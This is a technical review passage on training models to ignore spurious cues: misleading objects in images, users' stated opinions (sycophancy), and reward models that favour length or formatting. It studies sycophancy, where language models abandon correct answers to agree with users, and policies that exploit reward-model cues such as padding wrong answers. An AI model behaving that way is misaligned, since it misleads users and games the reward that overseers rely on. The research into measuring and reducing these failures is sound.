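Training on the generated images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on photographs with unfamiliar misleading objects. The trained model scored about the same on generated test images (75.6%), so the improvement carried over fully to photographs. In several earlier cases, such as the classifiers trained on a mixture of real and generated pictures, improvements carried over less well.

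There were ten times as many generated images as photographs, so the generated images were not necessarily better training material. A fairer comparison would use one generated image per cue. Training on ordinary questions alone raised Llama's score by seven points, so part of its gain is unrelated to misleading objects.

Here too, the "unseen" test cues were new but came from the same categories as the training cues. A model trained on ski poles and umbrellas, for example, was tested on other objects that suggest the wrong activity or weather. Holding out a whole category, such as all the questions about conspicuous figures, would be a harder test of generalization.

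### The cost on ordinary questions

After training on the generated images, Qwen's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points and Llama's by almost 17. Adding an equal number of ordinary questions to the training data roughly halved these losses but also reduced the gain in resistance to misleading objects. Qwen's gain on the photographs shrank from 43 points to 30.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common misleading pictures are. If they make up a share s of the questions, the version of Qwen trained only on misleading images has the higher overall accuracy when

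43.2 s > 14.0 (1 − s)

which requires s to be above about 24%. For the version trained on the mixture, the threshold is about 19%. The reviewers accepted only 194 of 55,911 questions, or 0.35%. That count misses every misleading picture that GPT-4o answered correctly, but the true share is surely far below 19% in collections like these. For everyday use, the original model would therefore be the better choice.

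Yang and colleagues also varied the share of misleading images in the training data from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, keeping the total number of images fixed. As the share rose, both models became more accurate on the test cues and less accurate on ordinary questions. The researchers take this as a sign that more diverse cues improve generalisation. But they replaced whole cues at a time, so a higher share of misleading images always came with more kinds of cue. Comparing a model trained on 10 images of each of 50 cues with one trained on 50 images of each of 10 cues, with the same number of ordinary questions, would separate the effect of diversity from the effect of the number of misleading images.

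### Looking at the whole scene or avoiding the obvious answer

According to Yang and colleagues, the fine-tuned models appear to have learned to use the whole scene. That would explain the transfer to new cues. It could also explain the worse performance on ordinary questions, where an umbrella usually does indicate rain and a model that no longer uses it loses a helpful cue.

The same results could also arise if the model learned to avoid whatever answer an object suggests. Every generated training image contained an object that suggested a wrong answer, so this strategy would work well in training. It relies on a reversed cue, like the one in the X-ray model that treated one disease as evidence against another. The strategy would also transfer to new objects, because the model had already learned from its earlier training what umbrellas and ski poles usually go with. It would lower accuracy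 on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

The models can't have reversed every answer. With two options per question, that would have cut Qwen's accuracy on ordinary questions from 81% to 19%, and it fell only to 67%. But all the figures are consistent with a model that avoided the obvious answer only when one object stood out.

Images in which the object suggests the right answer would show whether the fine-tuned models take in the whole scene or only avoid the obvious answer. Shown an umbrella in heavy rain, the first kind of model would answer "rainy" and the second "sunny". Yang and colleagues did not run this test, although ten such images for each of the 124 questions would have cost about $100 at the price they paid. They also did not test the fine-tuned models on the matching images without the object, which would at least have shown whether accuracy had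 fallen on otherwise similar scenes.

Such images would be useful for training too, because they would balance the misleading ones. The ordinary questions in the mixture don't do this, because they mostly involve other objects.

### Option B

The gain may also come partly from the answer format. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* that option B is the correct answer to more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions. A model that always chose B would therefore score higher than all 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested.

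When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a different set of 641 questions, its SpuriVerse score rose from 39.6% to 50.2%. After they shuffled the answer options, the fine-tuned model scored 40.2% and the original 39.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from the position of the answers. Yang and colleagues do not report shuffling the options. A preference for B can't explain all of Qwen's 78.4%, but it could explain some of the rise and some of the drop on ordinary questions.

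Shuffling would not detect a preference for the word "no". If every question has either two or four options, the guessing rate of 40.7% implies that about 63% of them have two. Many of these are presumably yes-or-no questions in which the misleading object suggests "yes".

### Keeping the gain without the loss

Ye and colleagues tried to make a system resistant to misleading objects without training it on misleading images. Their system, VISTA, splits the work between two models. A language model receives the question but not the image, sends short queries such as "What are the men holding?" to a vision-language model, and combines the replies into an answer. The vision-language model receives only the image and the current query, and must refuse queries that require interpretation. In one SpuriVerse image, scaffolding and work clothes led Qwen to answer that some men were assembling part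 of a building. VISTA checked what the men were doing and answered correctly.

The researchers trained only the language model, using reinforcement learning on the 641 questions with a reward for each correct final answer. The table shows percentage accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the vision-language model. The SpuriVerse options were shuffled. SeedBench consists of ordinary questions.

| Method | SpuriVerse | SeedBench |
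|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 37.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen alone, reasoning step by step | 47.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen fine-tuned on the 641 questions | 34.8 | 75.7 |
| VISTA before training | 46.3 | 68.9 |
| VISTA after training | 53.8 | 76.4 |
| VISTA after training, without refusals | 51.4 | 77.3 |

VISTA gained 16 points on SpuriVerse without doing worse on ordinary questions. Its training questions were not chosen to contain misleading objects, so training did little to reward avoiding the obvious answer. However, step-by-step reasoning alone produced ten of the 16 points and scored slightly higher on SeedBench. In the last two rows, refusing broad queries added 2.4 points on SpuriVerse but lowered the SeedBench score by 0.9, a mild version of the trade-off that Yang and colleagues found.

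Accuracy on ordinary questions fell again when Ye and colleagues paired the trained language model with Gemma 3, a vision-language model it had not been used with before. Compared with Gemma alone, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 43.9% on SpuriVerse but fell from 67.9% to 64.4% on SeedBench. VISTA also depends on the vision-language model's output. In a review of 100 wrong answers from three test sets, 56 were due to that model's mistakes or unsuitable refusals.

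Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, made a model less reliant on a different cue, the wording of questions about videos, without the trade-off in ordinary accuracy. They removed every training question that GPT-5-mini could answer from the text alone, which left 69% of the data. After reinforcement learning on the remaining questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved slightly, from 42.9% to 45.2% on questions that require the video and from 54.6% to 56.8% overall.

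There seem to be no published SpuriVerse scores for models released in 2026, so it is unclear how well the results for these 15 models describe current ones. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on video questions without showing them the video. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 58.2% of the questions in one collection correctly, compared with 53.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% for guessing. Newer models can evidently answer more questions from the wording alone, though this doesn't show how much they rely on the wording when they have the video.

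## Language models that follow the user's opinion

The wording of a question can also reveal what the user believes. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to fit its answer to that belief even when the belief has no bearing on what is correct. The user's stated view is the cue, and the content of the question is the core feature. Human raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so training a model with a reward based on their ratings can cause sycophancy. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that instruction tuning (fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions) also increases sycophancy, and they tried to remove it with training data generated from text templates.

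### Opinion questions and false sums

Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. They began with three sets of questions on language research, philosophy and politics, which Perez and colleagues had published in 2022. Each prompt opens with a short biography that reveals the user's views, then asks a question with no agreed answer. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view.

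The share of answers that matched the user's opinion rose by 19.8 percentage points from the 8B to the 62B model and by another 10.0 points at 540B. Instruction tuning raised it by 26.0 points in the 8B model. When the researchers removed the biographies, the models had no strong preference for the answers that would have matched them, so the biographies were causing the agreement. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user, and that models may not learn from instruction-tuning data to distinguish opinions from instructions.

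Testing whether a model will abandon a correct answer to agree with the user requires questions that have a correct answer. The researchers therefore wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, one for each pair of numbers from 1 to 50. They multiplied each true total by a random factor of at least 100,000. When the prompt contained no opinion, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected nearly all of these sums. When the prompt came from a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, all the models tended to agree too.

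### A professor with a random opinion

Wei and colleagues used 17 public datasets of labeled text to break the link between opinion and answer. A program turns a text and its label into a true or false claim and puts the claim in a fixed template. In one example, the user introduces himself as Daniel Acevedo, a 69-year-old professor at Stanford with a PhD in linguistics from MIT. He disagrees with the claim that "this movie is great" is positive sentiment, and asks whether the model agrees with it. The correct answer is "Agree", because the dataset labels the sentence as positive.

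The program randomly chooses the name, age, universities and order of the answer options. It also randomly decides whether the claim is true and whether the professor agrees with it, which gives four equally likely cases:

| Claim | Professor | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Agrees | Agree |
| "This movie is great" is positive sentiment | Disagrees | Agree |
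| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Agrees | Disagree |
| "This movie is great" is not positive sentiment | Disagrees | Disagree |

The examples are balanced, like the set of cows and camels. The professor's opinion is right as often as it is wrong, so a model gains no advantage in training from either agreeing with him or contradicting him.

### Removing claims the model doesn't know

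A model can learn that truth doesn't depend on the user's opinion only if it can tell what is true. If it doesn't know whether a claim is true, the correct answer looks random, and Wei and colleagues feared that training on such claims would teach the model to answer at random whenever a user gave an opinion. They took 100,000 generated prompts, removed the opinions, and asked each model whether the claims were true. They dropped every prompt whose claim the model had judged wrongly, so each model had its own training set.

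Without this filter, the 62B model behaved erratically on the false sums when the user agreed with them. With it, the model was almost always right. The filter didn't help the 8B model, which agreed with the false sums either way.

Lucky guesses probably explain the difference. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the claims and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. Among the claims that pass the filter, the share it doesn't know is

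(1 − k) / (1 + k)

At k = 0.8, the filter reduces the unknown share from 20% to 11%. At k = 0, every claim that passes is still unknown. The 8B model judged the bare claims barely better than chance, so most of the claims in its filtered set must have been lucky guesses. The filter may also have helped the larger models by removing claims with wrong labels or confusing wording, such as the claim that "In price soared oil" is "not Unacceptable Sentence".

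### Results by model size

The researchers fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on a mix of five parts generated data to one part ordinary instruction data. This took from 20 minutes on 64 chips to six hours on 512 chips. The table includes a second 62B model, Flan-cont-PaLM.

| Model | Drop in answers matching the user, opinion questions (points) | False sums that the user agrees with, after training |
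|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | 8.8 | Always agreed |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 4.7 | Rejected nearly all |
| Flan-cont-PaLM-62B | 10.0 | Rejected nearly all |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | Between 4.7 and 8.8 | Rejected nearly all |

The training stopped the three larger models from following the user's opinion on the false sums, but only reduced how often they followed it on the opinion questions. Even the 8B model's drop of 8.8 points was only a third of the increase from instruction tuning.

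The data mix also affected the two tests differently. For the larger models, 16% generated data was enough to change the answers to the sums, while answers to the opinion questions improved most with shares above 66%. Leaving out the instruction data entirely worsened performance on the sums. Training beyond 1,000 steps gradually made the models more sycophantic again on the opinion questions.

Wei and colleagues found no clear loss of general ability. Average scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, changed by −1.6 to +0.6 points. Another 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning changed them by −3.6 to +0.7 points. But these benchmarks contain no user opinions, so they can't test whether a model now disregards users' correct opinions.

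The false sums can't show this either, because disagreeing is always correct, so a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score. Wei and colleagues considered adding true sums, which are harder to judge than obviously false ones such as 49 + 48 = 2,000,000, but found that the models couldn't reliably recognise them even when the user gave no opinion.

### Did the models learn to ignore opinions or only the template?

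The models improved on arithmetic and on questions without a correct answer, although the training data contained neither, so they had learned more than a response to particular claims. But the improvement was greatest on arithmetic and questions about language research, whose prompts resemble the training template, and smaller on philosophy and politics, where the biographies are worded differently. The tests were also limited to multiple-choice questions with a single user message.

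Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, later applied the method to a newer model, the small open model SmolLM3-3B, using 800 true-or-false questions, each with and without a user's opinion. On 100 held-out questions, adding the opinion changed 24% of the answers before training and 1% after. Under a second prompt, which also asked the model to predict how many people would answer "true", the share of changed answers fell from about 27% to 2%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose by 22 percentage points under both prompts, so the model hadn't just settled on one answer.

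This is good evidence that the method still works when the test resembles the training data. The held-out questions came from the same collection as the training questions, and Mytsyk and colleagues trained the model only once. Their own method rewards a model for answers that appear more often among its samples than those samples predict. It needs no correct answers, but the flip rate after training was still 4%, and it used about 85 times as much computation.

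Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) reported much weaker results in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They fine-tuned three 7B models on the same kind of synthetic data and tested them on SycophancyEval, an existing set of questions in which users state false beliefs. The table shows percentages, and its last row comes from a separate test in which users are right.

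| | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a false belief | 48.9 | 48.4 | 56.7 |
| Accuracy with a false belief, before training | 6.8 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Accuracy with a false belief, after training | 20.1 | 23.8 | 21.6 |
| Correct suggestions accepted, after training | 35.2 | 27.4 | 46.7 |

Training recovered only 22–39% of the accuracy lost to the false beliefs. The improvement also seems not to have carried over to another form of pressure, in which the user doubts a correct answer and asks whether the model is sure. Llama 2 was right in 8.2% of these cases after training, compared with 12.4% for the untrained model in the main test. Beigi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they may have had less reason to tune this one well.

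In *BrokenMath* (2025), the user implies a false belief by asking for a proof of a false theorem. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on about 13,000 synthetic examples reduced the rate of sycophantic answers only from 55.6% to 51.0%. A false theorem is much harder to spot than a false sum, so some of the remaining failures may be due to weak mathematical ability rather than deference. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by counting only questions that the model answers correctly when the user gives no opinion.

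Testing in longer conversations is another gap. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced a test with five rounds of pressure, and *SPINE* (2026) extends this to as many as 25 rounds, adapting each challenge to the model's last reply. Mytsyk and colleagues tested their own method over five rounds but left the synthetic-data method out of that comparison.

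### Training for the same answer with and without the opinion

Consistency training, a newer approach, uses counterfactual pairs directly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. The first records the model's answer to a plain question and trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains a leading opinion. The second trains the model to match its internal activity across the two prompts, and it reduced sycophancy equally well. Neither version requires a dataset of correct answers, and using the model's own fresh answers avoids training it on outdated ones.

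*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses pairs in which the user always backs a wrong option. As with the misleading objects in SpuriVerse, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, unless the pairs also include users who are right.

### Over-correction

An over-corrected model may dismiss a user's valid correction or answer against the user's opinion. Beigi and colleagues tested whether models dismissed valid corrections, using 1,000 questions that the models had first answered incorrectly. The user then suggested the right answer while saying they weren't sure. Models trained on the synthetic data accepted 27–47% of these suggestions, compared with 61–75% for models that were only prompted to reason step by step.

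Beigi and colleagues call this severe over-correction, but they don't report how many suggestions the models accepted without such a prompt before training. A model that fully ignored opinions would also keep its wrong answer every time, so an acceptance rate of 27–47% means that the models still depended on the user's view. This test also can't distinguish ignoring users from contradicting them. That would require questions that the model gets right, with a user who agrees, because only a model that contradicts users would then change its answer.

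An instruction in the prompt can produce this reversal. According to *SWAY* (2026), telling Claude Haiku and Claude Opus not to be sycophantic made them more likely to disagree with the user. The same instruction made Llama more sycophantic.

Ignoring the user is the right policy only if the user's opinion carries no information. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives its own answer a probability p. A user who is right with probability r, and whose errors are unrelated to the model's, chooses the other answer. The odds that the model is right are then

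p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r

The template data teaches the model that users are right half the time, even when a linguistics professor gives an opinion about linguistics. This makes r 0.5 and the second factor 1, so the opinion doesn't change the odds. With p = 0.6 and r = 0.8, the odds would fall from 1.5 to 0.375, and the model should switch its answer. For 1 + 1 = 956446, p is so close to 1 that even a very reliable user shouldn't change the answer. A model could therefore reject every false sum and still give weight to users' opinions when it is less certain.

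Current models have trouble separating a user's opinion from trustworthy information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested models on questions with a conflicting suggestion from either the user or a source described as trustworthy. The suggestion was correct for half of the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% of the user's suggestions, but also only 27% of the trustworthy source's. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. In a related test, the models behaved about the same whether they were told that the user or only a private grader would see the answer, which suggests that they weren't agreeing just to please the user.

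Shapira and colleagues also tried prompts against sycophancy and, in open models, directly changing internal activity. Both methods made the models less receptive to trustworthy sources as well as to users. The researchers didn't test synthetic training data, but the 2023 template seems capable of causing the same problem, because it contains no opinion that deserves weight. A template could instead state how often each source has been right and make that source's opinions correct at that rate, so that the model would have to learn when to change its answer.

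## Reward models that prefer length and formatting

To train a language model on human ratings, developers usually first use the ratings to train a second network, called a reward model. It takes a question and an answer and returns a score that estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers then train the language model, called the policy in this setting, to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model has learned to favor long answers or bullet points, the policy learns to write long answers with bullet points.

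The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the one that a rater preferred. With scores s_A and s_B, the reward model's probability that A is the preferred answer is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If a reward model scores two answers 3 and 2, for example, it predicts a 73% probability that a rater prefers the first. Training raises this probability for the answers that raters chose, but the labels don't include the raters' reasons.

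*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) describes two ways a reward model can learn a spurious cue such as length. The preferred answer may be longer on average, so that length directly predicts the winner. Length may also correlate with a core feature such as completeness, since complete answers take more words, and the model can then use length in place of that feature. Both correlations come from the source of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't help.

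### Why the error grows when a policy is trained on it

Suppose a reward model gives one point for a correct answer and 0.2 points for every extra hundred words. If the answers in each training pair never differ by more than 200 words, the longer one gains at most 0.4 points from its length, so a correct answer always outscores a wrong one. But a policy trained with this reward model can add 600 words to a wrong answer, gain 1.2 points and outscore a short correct one.

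Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, measured this kind of failure on mathematics problems. They compared a standard reward model with InfoRM, which is designed to discard information that is irrelevant to people's preferences. The two models were almost equally accurate at ranking pairs of responses, at 67.9% and 66.1%. But the policy trained with the standard model solved 67.8% of the problems, while the one trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0%, down from 66.9% before this training. InfoRM's predicted reward had diverged sharply from the policy's true accuracy. A reward model's accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a policy will perform after being trained to maximize its reward.

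The direction of a cue can vary too. On these problems, the earlier reward models tended to score longer answers lower.

### How Crome makes its training pairs

Crome is a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. It tries to weaken surface cues without anyone having to list them. The starting point is UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 preference pairs. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash then does most of the work:

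- It reads a question with its two answers and names five qualities that should matter for that question, with a weight for each.
- It rewrites the preferred answer to make one quality worse, and the rejected answer to make one quality better, while trying to leave everything else alone. The better version of each answer gets the label "preferred".
- It checks whether each rewrite changed only the intended quality.

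Other pairs are labelled as ties. Srivastava and colleagues take two answers to one question, original or rewritten, and put them under an unrelated question. Both are now useless, so neither should score higher, however long or well formatted it is. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the training loss for a tie is

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A difference of 2 raises it to 1.13.

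A filter then drops the pairs that a standard reward model already handles well. It keeps a rewritten pair only if the standard model assigns the right answer a probability below 80%, and a tie only if the model assigns one side a probability above 70%. The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

### One question through both kinds of pair

In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The preferred answer has an introduction, a table that explains how each cause warms the planet, and a closing remark that there are other causes. The rejected answer has a table with shorter descriptions and refers the reader to a "Table 1" that doesn't exist. Gemini's output lists five weighted attributes: accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1).

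It rewrites the preferred answer to be inaccurate, claiming that greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter. The table and length barely change, so a reward model can only rank this pair correctly by using the content.

The improved version of the rejected answer explains how greenhouse gases trap heat and how darker ground absorbs more sunlight, which makes it more accurate but also longer. The longer answer is again preferred, so this pair reinforces the correlation between length and preference. Pairing the same two answers with an unrelated question, such as how to boil an egg, makes them a tie, so the longer answer is no longer preferred.

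Format is a core feature for this question because the user asked for a table. One rewrite damages the format by turning the table into running text, and another damages conciseness by adding repetition. The reward model learns to score both versions lower, so in the second case it learns to prefer the shorter answer. Gemini's attempt to make the rejected answer more concise failed the check.

A reward model could satisfy every tie and still reward length on all ordinary questions. It could first check whether an answer fits the question, and reward length only if it does. Srivastava and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that the ties teach the model to reward bullet points only in relevant answers. Similarly, a classifier trained on a balanced mixture of real and generated photographs can learn to follow the background only in the real ones.

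### Benchmark results

RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. reWordBench repeats the test after changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases, typos, added quotation marks or a different format for a mathematical answer. Its makers had not released reWordBench, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the description. The table gives accuracy in per cent for reward models based on Gemma-2-9B that take both answers as input together. RRM is an earlier method that reuses answers with other questions, without rewriting the answers.

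| Method | RewardBench | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 72.7 |

On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, where the old cues still work, all three were within about a point of each other (74.0–75.2%).

Crome is clearly the best of the three, but it is less clear that this is because it relies less on surface cues. Neither RewardBench nor reWordBench isolates the effect of length or bullet points. Nearly all of Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench comes from safety and reasoning. On hard chat questions it leads by about one point, and it falls 3.3 points behind RRM when the reward model scores each answer separately. The rewrites also give the reward model many new examples of subtly wrong content,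 which would help even if it still favored longer answers. Crome's accuracy was 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower, so Crome's higher score on reWordBench mostly reflects better ranking in general.

Some of the improvement probably comes from Gemini's knowledge. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, to write the data, Crome's lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method itself works, which is fair, but more than half of the lead on reWordBench depended on which model wrote the data.

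They also compared several kinds of ties. Rewritten pairs without ties did worst on both benchmarks. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best RewardBench score. The best reWordBench score came from ties in which Gemini rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one but kept its style. These ties don't have the loophole, because both answers fit the question. But they are only true ties if the rewrite matches the preferred answer's content, and Srivastava and colleagues found that it often didn't quite match.

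### Choosing the best of many answers

Srivastava and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write N answers to each question and selected the one that each reward model scored highest. They did not train a policy with Crome. Their test shows which of the sampled answers a reward model scores highest, but a policy in training can also move towards answers that the original model would almost never write.

GPT-4 then compared the chosen answers. With 4 answers to choose from, it preferred Crome's choice in 28.0% of cases and RRM's in 14.1%, and called the rest ties. With 32 answers, it preferred Crome's choice in 45.5% and RRM's in 22.0%. Crome won about two thirds of the decided cases at both sizes, so its win rate grew mainly because there were fewer ties. Ties probably fell because two reward models choose the same answer less often when there are more to choose from. Srivastava and colleagues instead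 interpret the growing win rate as robustness to rare cues that appear only among many answers.

Stronger selection made harmful answers more common, though the increase was smaller with Crome. As N rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the standard reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. Refusals of harmless requests became rarer over the same range, so all of the reward models seem to favour answering over refusing.

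### Edits that change only some core features

Crome edits only the qualities that Gemini names. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) uses a linear model to explain why incomplete edits can do harm. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, some core features with average yμ_r, and a cue with average yμ_s. A model fitted to such data uses both the core features and the cue, because both predict the label. If each example also has an edited copy in which the core features move to the other label's side, the cue stays the same, and the label flips, then the cue is equally common with both labels, and the best linear model gives it a weight of zero.

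If the edits change only some of the core features, the others stay the same when the label flips, just as the spurious cue does, so the model gives them zero weight too. Joshi and He give the example of a sentence about two children eating pizza. If every edit changes the verb, from "eating" to "drinking", a model learns to check only verbs and fails when a test sentence changes "two children" to "three children".

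One can work out how much this costs. Let all features have unit variance, let the core features and the cue be equally strong (‖μ_r‖ = ‖μ_s‖ = 1), and let a be the share of ‖μ_r‖² that belongs to the edited features. The error is the average squared difference from the ideal model's output, on data where the cue has become noise:

error without edits = 1/6

error with partial edits = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

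With a = 0.25, the second error is 0.30, almost twice the first. Joshi and He say that partial edits do worse than none when a is below about 0.767. Solving their equations as stated gives a threshold of 0.5 instead, but either way, edits that cover too little of the core signal are worse than no edits.

They then tested this on real text from SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs with entailment labels. Crowdworkers had made small edits to SNLI pairs that change the correct label. Joshi and He sorted these edits by type and trained RoBERTa on either 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, or 1,400 ordinary examples. Each column below shows accuracy in per cent on a test set with one type of edit.

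| Training data | Words swapped | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words swapped | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

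Training on swapped or inserted words helped most on edits of the same type and usually hurt on the others. The model trained on insertions was 14 points worse at handling negation than the ordinary model. Training on replaced phrases did less damage, probably because that category is broad and overlaps with the others.

The results were milder on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Training on swapped words raised accuracy on all five test sets, and only negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on other test sets. Edits made up 683 of the 9,427 training examples, compared with half on SNLI, so the model could still learn the other features from the unedited examples. Joshi and He also found that using more types of edit, with the size of the training set fixed, improved accuracy on MNLI, a different dataset. The crowdworkers' edits also strengthened two known cues,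 shared words and negation.

The linear argument applies less directly to reward models. In Joshi and He's data, every text has its own label, so a feature that stays the same while the label changes counts as irrelevant. A reward model learns from the difference between two answers. If both answers are equally polite, the pair doesn't change a linear reward model's weight on politeness. Training therefore neither reinforces nor removes the weight on a quality that Gemini doesn't name. Likewise, a pair that differs only in accuracy doesn't directly change the weight on length, which may be why rewritten pairs without ties did worst.

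### Faulty edits

An edit can also fail to change what it should, and such failures matter more when the original correlation is strong. Suppose the longer answer is preferred in a share ρ of the pairs. An editor copies every pair and reverses which answer is longer, but a share e of the edits fail and leave the lengths as they were. In the combined data, the longer answer is preferred in a share of

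½ + e(2ρ − 1) / 2

If one edit in ten fails, the longer response is preferred in 51% of pairs when ρ is 0.6 and in 54.5% when ρ is 0.95. Measured as the excess over 50%, the remaining link between length and preference is 4.5 times as large in the second case, even though the editor is the same.

Crome's edits can also go wrong by changing the cue along with the quality. Srivastava and colleagues prove that under ideal edits, the number of possible surface cues hardly affects the error in the learned reward, because it enters only through a logarithm. But the proof assumes that improving a core quality never changes a cue. The global-warming answer breaks this assumption because it became longer as it became more accurate. Srivastava and colleagues introduced the ties partly for such cases.

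### Choosing which ties to train on

Moya and colleagues define a tie more strictly, as two answers to the same question that have the same core features but different cues. They note that their theory doesn't cover RRM's ties, whose answers come from other questions and can also differ in content. The same objection applies to Crome's ties under unrelated questions.

They train the policy without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation, the policy's own probabilities supply the score: an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The difference in reward between the two answers in a tie is its margin m. If d is the difference in their cues, training on the tie pushes the cue weights with a gradient of

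(β / 2) tanh(m / 2) d

A tie between answers that the policy already scores equally has no effect. Selective Tie Learning therefore trains a model on the ordinary pairs first, measures the margin of every available tie, and keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction. A new model then trains on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to m tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 2 has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.2. Crome's filter similarly drops ties whose answers the standard model already scores about equally.

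Moya and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, using two tasks with planted cues. In the hotel task, the better hotel depends on price, distance and star rating. Seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age and the number of staff, follow the hotel's quality 85% of the time. A tie pairs two descriptions of the same hotel that differ only in the irrelevant details. In one tie, a hotel that costs $101 a night and is 5.7 miles from the convention centre appears once as a 19-year-old building with 130 staff and once as a 41-year-old building with 46. In the emoji task, a safe answer should always beat an unsafe one, and the safe answer nearly always contains more blue diamonds. A tie in this task pairs the safe answer with a copy that has the diamonds removed.

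In the test pairs, the cue was aligned with the better answer, unrelated to it, or aligned with the worse answer. Sensitivity is the average squared margin on held-out ties, so zero is ideal. A dash marks a figure the paper gives only in a chart.

| Task and ties added to 5,000 pairs | Aligned (%) | Unrelated (%) | Reversed (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, none | 97.8 | 73.4 | 30.5 | 27.4 |
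| Hotels, 500 at random | – | 85.7 | 74.6 | 5.1 |
| Hotels, 500 with largest margins | – | 92.9 | 92.1 | 1.4 |
| Hotels, all 2,000 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 0.5 |
| Emojis, none | 96.1 | 71.1 | – | 20.7 |
| Emojis, 500 at random | – | 77.5 | 59.3 | 5.2 |
| Emojis, 500 with largest margins | – | 81.3 | 68.4 | 2.1 |
| Emojis, all 2,000 | 92.6 | 84.0 | 75.5 | 0.7 |

On the hotels, the full set of ties nearly removed the dependence, and 500 well-chosen ties gave most of that reduction. A reversed cue would give high accuracy in the reversed test but low accuracy in the unrelated one, and no row has this pattern.

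The emoji cue was weakened but not removed, since accuracy still fell by 17 points between the aligned and the reversed test. The low sensitivity of 0.7 seems to contradict this, possibly because the ties used for training and those used to measure sensitivity both add diamonds only to safe answers, so neither would reveal a reaction to diamonds in unsafe ones.

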